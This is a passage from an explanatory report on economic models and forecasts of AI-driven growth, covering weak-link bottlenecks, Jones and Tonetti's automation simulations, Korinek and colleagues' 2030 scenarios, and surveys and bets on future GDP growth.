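Ord and Tadepalli also disagree about what the usual models leave out. When A stands for efficiency, these models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. Ord sees this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also make itself smarter. Tadepalli thinks the models overstate what efficiency can do while some tasks still need people. The two views are compatible if Tadepalli's applies before full automation and Ord's applies after it. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model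 isn't suited to the later period, because it assumes people always keep some share of the tasks.

### From better AI to higher output

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce goods and services. The feedback loop of AI improving AI requires only the narrow ones. AI might improve quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, but slowly at work that requires scarce data or judgement.

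Even narrow progress could come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two steps, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step a thousand times as efficient would not quite double the efficiency of the whole process. Progress would then stall until someone improved the other step.

Davidson and colleagues' condition can also be met without faster economic growth. If AI does just over 20% of hardware research and nothing else, the sum is above 1 and computing power accelerates without limit. But f_Y and f_A are both zero, so in this simple version output doesn't grow any faster. Growth in living standards speeds up only if AI also produces goods and services or improves the technology used to make them.

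## How tasks that stay slow limit growth

The economy's weak links, the essential tasks that improve slowly, limit how much better AI can raise output. This idea is also known as the O-ring theory. According to Conversable Economist, the name comes from the rubber seals that turned brittle in cold weather and caused the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Kremer built a theory of economic development on the same idea in 1993.

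Aghion, Jones and Jones brought the argument into the debate about AI. They started from Baumol's cost disease, in which work that improves slowly takes up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. Growth may therefore depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

### Output as a set of essential tasks

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a working paper revised several times, is the most detailed attempt to measure this effect. In its model, output requires a fixed list of tasks, which on a farm might include tilling the soil and planting the seed. Inventions add new ways of doing these tasks, so tilling passes from people with hand tools to an ox and plough, and then to a tractor steered by satellite.

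Either people or machines can do a given task, and firms use whichever is cheaper, so machines can completely replace people within a task. But one task can't easily replace another, because the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. For example, a farm that can till unlimited land can still harvest only what it has planted.

The model gives a simple formula for the most that AI could add by taking over some of the tasks. Write r for (1 − σ) ÷ σ, which is positive when σ is below 1. Total output Y then satisfies

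1 ÷ Y^r = the weighted sum, over all tasks, of 1 ÷ (output of the task)^r

1. In a competitive economy, each task's portion of this sum equals its share of total income.
2. Suppose AI makes tasks with a combined income share of s infinitely productive, and nothing else changes. Their terms fall to zero, because one divided by infinity is zero.
3. The sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old value, and so does 1 ÷ Y^r.
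4. Solving for Y gives

new Y ÷ old Y = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 2%. If AI took over half of all the work people do, s would be one third, because labour earns about two thirds of income. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in that work would raise output by 19%.

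| Work that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of income) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of labour's work (33%) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

At σ = 1 or above, every entry in the table would be infinite.

The 19% gain is a one-time rise in the level of output. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to American growth, nearly doubling it for that decade.

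The formula also leaves out an important benefit, because it assumes that workers replaced by AI don't move to the remaining tasks. If AI did half of people's work, and all the workers it replaced moved to the other half and were equally good at their new jobs, the number of people on each remaining task would double, and output would rise by 48% instead of 19%. Many office workers would be poor electricians, at least at first, so the true figure is probably between the two. Jones and Tonetti treat the formula as a warm-up exercise, and their full model lets workers move.

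### Evidence on the elasticity between tasks

No one has measured σ directly. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour. They cite Gechert and colleagues, who reviewed many such studies and argue for an average of 0.3, Oberfield and Raval, who estimate 0.5 to 0.7, and Young, who estimates 0.4 to 0.5. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks that machines already do, and they also give machines new tasks. Giving machines new tasks makes capital and labour look easier to swap than tasks are, so σ should be lower than these estimates.

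Spending on computers provides separate evidence. If σ is below 1, computers' share of income should fall when the price of computing drops steeply, because people don't buy enough extra computing to make up for the lower price. In American private business, that share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are now far more widely used. The earlier rise is consistent with σ below 1 if computers were taking on new tasks quickly in those years.

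This is reasonable evidence that σ has been below 1, but it doesn't give a precise value. It also describes firms as they were organised at the time. With more time, a firm can redesign its work so that it no longer needs a slow task. For example, a bank that moves its customers to an app doesn't need to automate counter service. If such reorganisation raised σ to 0.75, automating half of labour's work would more than triple output.

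### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti next use the model to explain American productivity growth. They take output, capital, labour and income shares from official statistics, covering private business from 1950 to 2023, farming from 1950 to 2021 and four industries from 1987 to 2017. Their main equation is

growth of TFP = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

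The baseline is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, plus other gains such as higher quality. Machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, in percentage points a year.

Official statistics don't show which tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was at different dates. The estimated automated share for private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

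The calculation also relies on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that, on average, firms automate tasks that use at least as much labour as the typical human task. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as complex mathematics, is often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are hard for machines. Work that people do badly takes up a lot of labour, so machines are likely to take it over first.

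Automation leaves the same workforce with fewer tasks, so more people work on each remaining task. At σ = 0.3, automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year makes labour 2.4% more effective each year (1.7 ÷ 0.7). But labour's measured effectiveness grew by 2.3% a year, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1% at most. Since TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital earned 35% of income, machines' lead must have been at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

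A baseline near zero means that people have hardly improved at any given task since 1950. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be at inverting a matrix by hand than a graduate of 1950. They suspect not much better. (The official figures count the gains from longer schooling separately.)

In this model, replacing a worker with a machine doesn't raise productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker. If it improves 3.6 percentage points a year faster, and wages and machine prices don't change, the machine would do the job at half the worker's cost after about 19 years.

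To measure the total contribution of automation, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%. The economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth. The next table shows how the minimum loss changes with σ.

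| Sector | Automation frozen in | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Computers | 1987 | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 48% | 57% | 74% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 37% | 50% | 73% |
| Software | 1987 | 25% | 50% | 95% |

A loss above 100% means productivity would have fallen. The loss is larger for private business as a whole than for the individual industries, mainly because the calculation freezes automation 37 years earlier for private business.

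The result depends even more on ChatGPT's estimates than on σ. If the true automation rate was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the minimum loss from freezing automation falls to a few percent of TFP growth. With σ at 0.5, as in Jones and Tonetti's January slides, halving the automation rate still leaves a loss of 45%. These are lower bounds, so the true losses could be larger, but the 87% figure is no more reliable than a language model's estimates of who did which job in 1950. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the weakest part of the work and said they planned to improve them.

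### Simulations of the next century

The second half of the paper adds the idea production function, with λ = 1 and β = 3. New ideas improve both machines and people, but machines much more. Research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, so automating production also automates research, which produces more ideas and, in turn, more automation.

Jones and Tonetti run this model forward from 2020 under two assumptions. In the first, machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 points a year. Growth then rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, according to the March draft, though its chart seems to show growth reaching that rate nearer 2060. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with growth constant at 2%.

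In the second scenario, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. These dates are already too early, because the simulated economy was growing at 4.2% in 2020, about twice the usual American rate. If the whole economy began to behave like computing in 2026, income on the same path would become infinite in the mid-2060s.

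In a talk in May, Jones presented slightly faster versions of both simulations. In the first, income in 2060 was 15% above trend, and in the second, growth reached 13% by 2040.

### The last 3% of tasks

The long-run outcome depends on the few tasks that are hardest to automate. Historical data can't show whether machines will ever do them, so Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities.

If machines can eventually do every task, capital ends up earning all income and growth becomes hyperbolic. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth speeds up for decades and then falls back to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. Almost all income then goes to workers, even though machines do 97% of the tasks, because machines produce so much that their output is worth very little, while human work remains scarce. If the share of human tasks shrinks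 towards zero but never reaches it, capital's share of income stays at a little over a third.

When machines keep their historical lead, all three cases look almost the same for the next 75 years. A slow rise in growth this century would therefore be weak evidence of which case the economy was in.

The third case is the most sensitive to the assumptions. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback loop with a number called Φ, which is roughly

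Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

With people improving by 0.5% a year, 1.7% of the remaining tasks automated each year, σ at 0.3 and output growing by 3%, Φ is about 1. For the computer industry, where the automation rate is about 4%, it is about 2. The full calculation gives 0.95 and 2.06. Above 1, growth is hyperbolic. Below 1, growth per person eventually settles at

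Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

If Φ is 0.95 and the population grows by 1% a year, the long-run growth rate is 19% a year, though the economy would take a very long time to get close to it. If Φ is 0.90, the long-run rate is 9%. The historical data are far too rough to distinguish a Φ of 0.90 from 0.95 or 1.05.

A change between drafts shows the problem. Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 in January and 0.3 in March.

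| | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, minimum in any sector | 5 points a year | 3 points a year |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 | 134% | 87% |
| Gain from automating half of labour's work | 50% | 18% |
| Income above trend in 2040, at the historical pace | 4% | 3% |
| Income above trend in 2060, at the historical pace | 19% | 13% |
| Φ at the historical pace | 1.40 | 0.95 |

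(The formula gives 19% for half of labour's work, which the March draft rounds down to 18%.)

The projections for 2040 barely moved, because the model has to match the past and growth changes slowly at first, but the projections for the distant future changed completely. In the January projections, income reached infinity even if people always kept a dwindling share of the tasks, after about 178 years by a rough calculation. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a seminar that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, says that full automation leads to infinite income in about two centuries, with rapid growth starting only after 75 years. In the March projections, Φ was below 1 and income no longer reached infinity if people kept a dwindling share of the tasks. The lower σ probably explains most of this change, since raising σ to 0.5 in the formula for Φ gives 1.3.

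### Weak links in research

Research has its own essential steps, such as choosing a question, building equipment, running an experiment and interpreting the result. Aghion's co-author Benjamin Jones studies these steps in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises his argument that steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit what AI can add to the production of ideas.

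The formula for output also works for research if s is AI's share of research costs. Suppose AI makes the steps that account for half of those costs infinitely productive. If σ between steps is 0.5, research effort doubles, which eventually raises A by 26% when λ = 1 and β = 3. If σ is 0.3, research effort rises by 35% and A eventually rises by about 10%. In both cases, the level of A rises but its long-run growth rate stays the same.

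Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This is a weaker obstacle if AI can choose hypotheses too. Mathematics and programming require few physical steps, but a clinical trial still has to wait for patients to recover or fall ill.

### Whether automation could outrun history

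Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept the logic of weak links but doubt that the remaining tasks will stay slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that nothing in their model is specific to AI, and that an economist could have written down its main parts ten years ago. The model has only one stock of ideas, which raises productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern. But in practice, a company that removed a bottleneck could earn a great deal, so inventors would concentrate on the slowest tasks.

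Farboodi, Koh and Xia model a similar process in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026). Using machines on a task produces data that makes them better at it. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, firms put more of their machines into the tasks with the least data. Improvement then spreads across the economy until automation is complete. A low σ therefore makes each bottleneck slow growth more, but it also increases the incentive to remove it. The model assumes that machines can learn any task from enough data, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether they can.

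Coey also suggests counting AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers could grow as fast as companies invest in them. This would relieve the labour shortage that slows the simulated economy. He adds that AI might raise λ by directing research better and lower β by helping scientists combine earlier work. If so, estimates from the past would be a poor guide. People and machines also often share a task, so better machines could speed up human work in the bottlenecks without replacing anyone. Coey acknowledges that these extensions are much easier to suggest than to model.

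Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that robots with the general abilities of a typical worker will arrive around the end of this decade, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti mention jobs that people are likely to keep for decades, including caring for a confused patient with dementia, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs the economy needs to grow. After that, σ, the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks, would hardly matter, because the remaining weak links would be inputs such as energy.

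This criticism is right that the industry figures, which end between 2017 and 2023, contain almost nothing about recent AI. The evidence for the alternative is also thin. It rests largely on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and on the claim that the same trend will extend to physical work. METR's test tasks don't include physical work such as lifting a patient or pulling cable through a wall.

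Even complete automation might not produce 30% growth immediately. Jones and Tonetti assume that people invest 20% of output, that the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output, and that 5% of it wears out each year, so the stock grows by 3% a year (20 ÷ 2.5 − 5). If machines did everything and became 10% more productive each year, output would at first grow by about 13%. Growth would then rise as better machines made more machines, and sooner if people invested more.

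Davidson and colleagues also extended their condition for hyperbolic growth to an economy with bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* reports their finding that hyperbolic growth is still possible if automation advances fast enough. When σ is below 1, automating any fixed share of tasks short of 100% is not enough, so machines have to keep taking over the remaining tasks.

Jones and Tonetti's model shows roughly how fast that would have to be. As long as capital's share of income is stable, output per person grows at about the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, plus any improvement in people themselves. The table ignores that improvement and sets σ at 0.3.

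| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Time for those tasks to halve | Growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (average since 1950) | 41 years | 2.4% |
| 7% | 10 years | 10% |
| 21% | 3.3 years | 30% |

Growth of 30% a year would therefore require automation about twelve times as fast as in the past. For growth to be hyperbolic, the automation rate has to keep rising, because a constant rate, however high, gives only steady growth.

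Jones would probably accept all of this, since growth in his own simulations becomes hyperbolic once machines can do every task. In his May talk he said that growth could explode, "but slowly". His example was the self-driving car, which has taken more than twenty years to develop since the 2005 robot car race held by DARPA, the American military research agency. He also noted that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

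Both examples come from a period when engineers built a separate system for each task. Bayesian Investor argues that newer systems can apply what they learn in one task to another. If so, the next difficult task could take much less than twenty years. Jones himself expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

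## Forecasts of AI-driven growth from scenario models and experts

Jones also worked on a model with a much shorter horizon, published in September 2026 by the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate how AI could affect the American economy by the start of 2030. Their three scenarios end with annual growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4%, compared with 2% without AI. They give no probabilities for the scenarios and do not regard them as predictions.

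### How the model turns AI into GDP

The model divides work into a great many small jobs, such as reviewing one contract. AI can affect only cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of American workers. The model leaves out advances in robots. Each scenario specifies how much human work AI can affect, how often people use it for that work, and how much more productive it makes each job. To a first approximation,

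gain in TFP = labour's share of income × share of work AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × gain per job

In the substantial scenario this is 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. (The 0.45 is a logarithm, equivalent to a productivity gain of 57%.)

GDP rises by 8.3%, much more than TFP, because AI that replaces workers needs computers and other capital. In the model, investors increase the capital stock by 3% for every 1% rise in what capital earns. The stock ends up 13.8% larger, which accounts for more than half of the rise in GDP.

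| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All human work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per job | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
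| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the share of work done with AI rises 21-fold in three and a half years. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, this would probably require both self-improving AI and rapid adoption.

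New ideas contribute almost nothing to the 15%. Research gets the same share of GDP with AI as without it, so in the extreme scenario its budget ends up about a third larger. With β near 3, a permanent increase of that size would eventually raise A by only about 10%, and by 2030 A is only 0.6% higher. The model also treats AI progress as an assumption rather than a result of research, so it leaves out the feedback loops in Davidson and colleagues' model. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound, and more than one of their reviewers thought it might be too low.

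The 15% is also a growth rate for one year, not a new steady pace. It reflects how fast AI is spreading through cognitive work, and the amount of that work is limited. With the model's σ of 0.5, the weak-links formula implies that making all cognitive work infinitely productive would raise output by about 60%, before counting extra capital and workers who move to other jobs. Growth after that would depend on physical work and new ideas.

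In 2025, Erdil and colleagues published GATE, an integrated assessment model from the research group Epoch AI. It calculates how much investors would spend on computing, how much work the resulting AI could automate and how output would respond. Growth in the model can then pay for more AI. Korinek and colleagues use GATE as one benchmark for their extreme scenario, which is far above conventional forecasts.

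### Why two estimates from 2024 differ tenfold

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used essentially the same formula in 2024 to estimate that AI would add 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it that same year and got 0.68 points a year. The inputs below come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The last column starts from Acemoglu's ten-year total of 0.66% and replaces his inputs, one at a time, with those of Aghion and Bunel.

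| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could do | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

The first two inputs account for most of the gap. Multiplying them gives the share of work AI would do, which is about 5% in Acemoglu's estimate and 30% in Aghion and Bunel's. Acemoglu thought most of the exposed tasks had low value, could not yet be reliably automated, or both. Aghion and Bunel based their exposure figure on ratings of what GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could do with additional software. Karger and colleagues note that Aghion and Bunel expected the gains to be temporary unless AI also automated the production of ideas.

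Both estimates are now more useful as history than as forecasts. In the modest scenario, AI does 4% of work and cuts costs by about 26%, almost the same as Acemoglu's inputs, but over the six years from 2024 to 2030 instead of ten. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of work by 2030, the share Aghion and Bunel assumed for a full decade, and saves more on each job.

Later estimates have not all been higher. In 2024, OECD economists estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. In 2025, they estimated that it would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to growth in labour productivity, which also includes the effect of extra capital, in the countries most exposed to AI. The same year, the Penn Wharton Budget Model projected that AI would raise GDP by a total of only 1.5% by 2035.

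Acemoglu has since signed an open letter calling for research and safeguards before AI causes a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution". More than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed it in July 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). His signing shows that he takes a large change seriously, but the letter is not a new growth estimate. In November 2026 the MIT Stone Center still listed his figure as 0.07 points.

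### The case against double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) argue that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline but stress that the uncertainty is enormous. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively and accept that standard growth theory allows very fast growth, but they question how quickly better AI would raise GDP.

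They recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as large grows by 16.6%. The extreme scenario's 15.4% is a continuously compounded rate, equivalent to 16.6% compounded annually. Thirty years at that rate would make the economy a hundred times as large. Asking this way is a good check on whether people believe their own predictions, but it doesn't show how fast an economy can grow.

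Moll and Imas also list five assumptions, all of which they say must hold for double-digit growth:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, and not on goods that still need human contact, untidy manual work or scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
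5. AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

The extreme scenario does not require all five. It reaches 15% growth without automating any physical work and with almost no help from faster research outside AI, but it depends on the gains arriving quickly. If the same 32% rise in GDP took 10 to 15 years, it would add only two or three percentage points a year, for total growth of about 4–5%, which is Moll and Imas's baseline. A large part of the disagreement is therefore about how soon the gains arrive, and a much smaller part is about their size.

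The second assumption matters less by 2030 than it would later. Korinek and colleagues already treat tasks as hard to substitute for one another. If all displaced workers found new jobs immediately, lowering the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) in their model from 0.5 to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 would reduce GDP in the extreme scenario by only about 1%. Weak links would slow growth much more once AI did most of the work.

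Investment is a more serious problem. The model starts with capital worth about three and a half years of GDP, so a 56% larger stock would add nearly two years of GDP. Building it between mid-2026 and 2030 would cost more than half of a normal year's GDP every year, on top of ordinary investment. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a larger response than five years of saving at historical rates would produce. They justify this by noting that computing equipment takes only a year or two to build and that investors around the world finance it.

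If the supply of capital is a third as responsive, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% higher than without AI, instead of 32%. If growth falls in proportion, it would be roughly 11%. This version still requires a capital stock a third larger, and average wages end up 9% lower than without AI.

The scenario also assumes that there are enough buyers for the extra output. Total labour income is only 0.5% higher than without AI, while capital income is 81% higher, so nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital, who have to spend or invest it. Korinek and colleagues say that their model cannot represent a slump in which job losses reduce spending and cause more job losses. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks and financial crises, so it cannot test the assumption about cyberattacks.

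This comparison weakens the claim that all five assumptions are necessary, at least for a single year of rapid growth. Sustaining such growth for a decade would be much harder without automated physical work or faster research. The investment figures also make the extreme scenario look unlikely by 2030, even if AI becomes as capable as that scenario requires. Moll and Imas add that GDP could miss some of AI's benefits, so people's lives might improve faster than measured output.

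### What experts and the public expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a survey from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with records of accurate prediction, and 401 members of the American public to predict average annual GDP growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. Participants gave one forecast based on all their beliefs and others that assumed a particular pace of AI progress.

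In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and costs no more. Robots can work in any home or factory, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. The table shows the median forecasts.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
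| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Even assuming that scenario, their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was only 3.5% a year, with a typical 10th-to-90th percentile range of 1% to 7%. Growth models in which machines do nearly all the work predict much faster growth. To explain their overall forecasts, economists mentioned slow adoption, ageing populations, policy responses and shortages of infrastructure. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but less convincing reasons to expect slow growth some twenty years after machines surpass people at most work.

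The survey would also miss a burst of growth in the 2030s, because it asked only about the five years before 2030 and the five years before 2050. Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues invited completed it. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region hardly changed the results, but no weighting can correct for unmeasured differences between those who took part and those who declined.

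Korinek and colleagues derived growth forecasts indirectly, from a survey of the public. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. The researchers put each person's answers into their model. Among the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median results were GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and growth of 5.3% a year by 2030. The middle half of the growth results ranged from 3% to 10%.

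That median implies average growth of about 3.4% a year from 2024 to 2030, one percentage point above what the public predicted when Karger and colleagues asked directly about GDP. Opinions may have changed between the surveys, and people may not connect their beliefs about AI with their beliefs about the economy. The 3.4% figure also depends on the model, including its generous assumption about investment.

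EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that in a separate survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, roughly four in five members of every group expected little about the world to look different by the end of 2030. That question was not about GDP.

### Wagers and company leaders

Moll has also bet on his view, with the philosopher Will MacAskill and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel taking the other side. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports the terms as the economist Arnold Kling described them. Moll pays $80,000 if American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033, and otherwise receives $20,000. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count. Robin Hanson, whose theory of growth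 modes predicts that output will one day double every few weeks, backs Moll.

At these odds, each side breaks even if the chance of such a year is 20%. The bet therefore suggests that Moll thinks the chance is lower and his opponents think it is higher. It doesn't exactly test his claim about double-digit growth, since growth of 12% would win him the money but prove the claim wrong. Growth in the extreme scenario would exceed 15% even after subtracting population growth.

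In the same EconoTimes report, the economist Gad Levanon forecasts average growth of 3–4% through 2031 if there is no recession. He expects a second investment boom as companies build products that use AI, such as robots and driverless trucks.

People who work at AI companies or invest in them often predict much faster growth. Moll and Imas quote several of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could raise growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, forecasts 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, endorsed the advice. Moll and Imas interpret this as 100% growth a year, but the quotation doesn't specify how often the economy would double. Two doublings in ten years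 would require only 15% growth a year.

In another Anthropic forecast, Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, told the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in October 2026 that American GDP could approach $44 trillion by 2030. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) attributes the figure to an internal Anthropic model. The forecast is less independent than it looks, since the figure matches the $44.4 trillion in the extreme scenario. That scenario has no probability attached, and Clark called the prospect outlandish.

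These people may know more than most economists about what AI will soon be able to do, but they also have a financial interest in high expectations. Moll and Imas suggest that these people may be assuming the rest of the economy will change as quickly as their own workplaces have.

### The forecasts compared

The rates below are for American GDP unless the table says otherwise.

| Author | Date | Horizon | Growth rate | Main assumption |
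|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Ten years | 0.07 points added to TFP growth | AI does about 5% of work |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | Ten years | 0.68 points added to TFP growth | AI does about 30% of work |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | The coming decade | 30% or more | AI soon surpasses people and automates research |
| Karger and colleagues, economists overall | 2025–26 | 2025–29 | 2.5% | AI improves, but adoption is slow |
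| Karger and colleagues, economists with rapid AI | 2025–26 | 2045–49 | 3.5% | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 |
| Karger and colleagues, AI experts with rapid AI | 2025–26 | 2045–49 | 5.3% | The same AI, with larger economic effects |
| Amodei | 2026 | Not specified | 10–15% | Highly capable AI quickly raises output |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | September 2026 | Year to January 2030 | 2.4% | AI does 4% of human work |
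| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | September 2026 | Year to January 2030 | 5.4% | AI does 12% of human work |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | September 2026 | Year to January 2030 | 15.4% | AI does 30% of human work, with a very large rise in investment |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | 10 to 15 years | 4–5% as a baseline | AI's effects reach the economy slowly |
| Levanon | November 2026 | Through 2031 | 3–4% | A second AI investment boom and no recession |

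## What current data show about output and research

It is too early to test most of these forecasts. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios all start from the estimate that AI does 1.4% of human work in mid-2026, and they diverge only after that. Their formula suggests that AI should have changed the statistics only slightly so far. Multiplying labour's share of income (0.60) by the share of work done with AI (0.014) and the logarithmic gain per job (0.30 to 0.45) gives a total rise in TFP of 0.25% to 0.4%. Spread over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's launch to mid-2026, that is about 0.1 percentage points a year.

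None of the main accounts of AI and growth included a forecast for late 2026, but the table shows roughly what each implies for it. In the hyperbolic account, AI improves AI research and the pace of progress keeps rising. In the weak-link account, AI transforms some tasks while others hold back total output. In the modest-effect account, which includes Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, AI can profitably do only a small part of the economy's work.

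| Evidence in late 2026 | Hyperbolic | Weak-link | Modest-effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity growth | Near its past average until AI does much more of the work | Near its past average | Near its past average |
| Discovery where AI can do every step | Very fast | Very fast | Somewhat faster |
| Discovery where some steps need people or equipment | Faster before long | Little changed, with growing backlogs | Little changed |
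| Progress in AI itself | Speeding up by more than the growth of staff and computing explains | Steady, or slightly faster | Steady |

### Investment, adoption and prices

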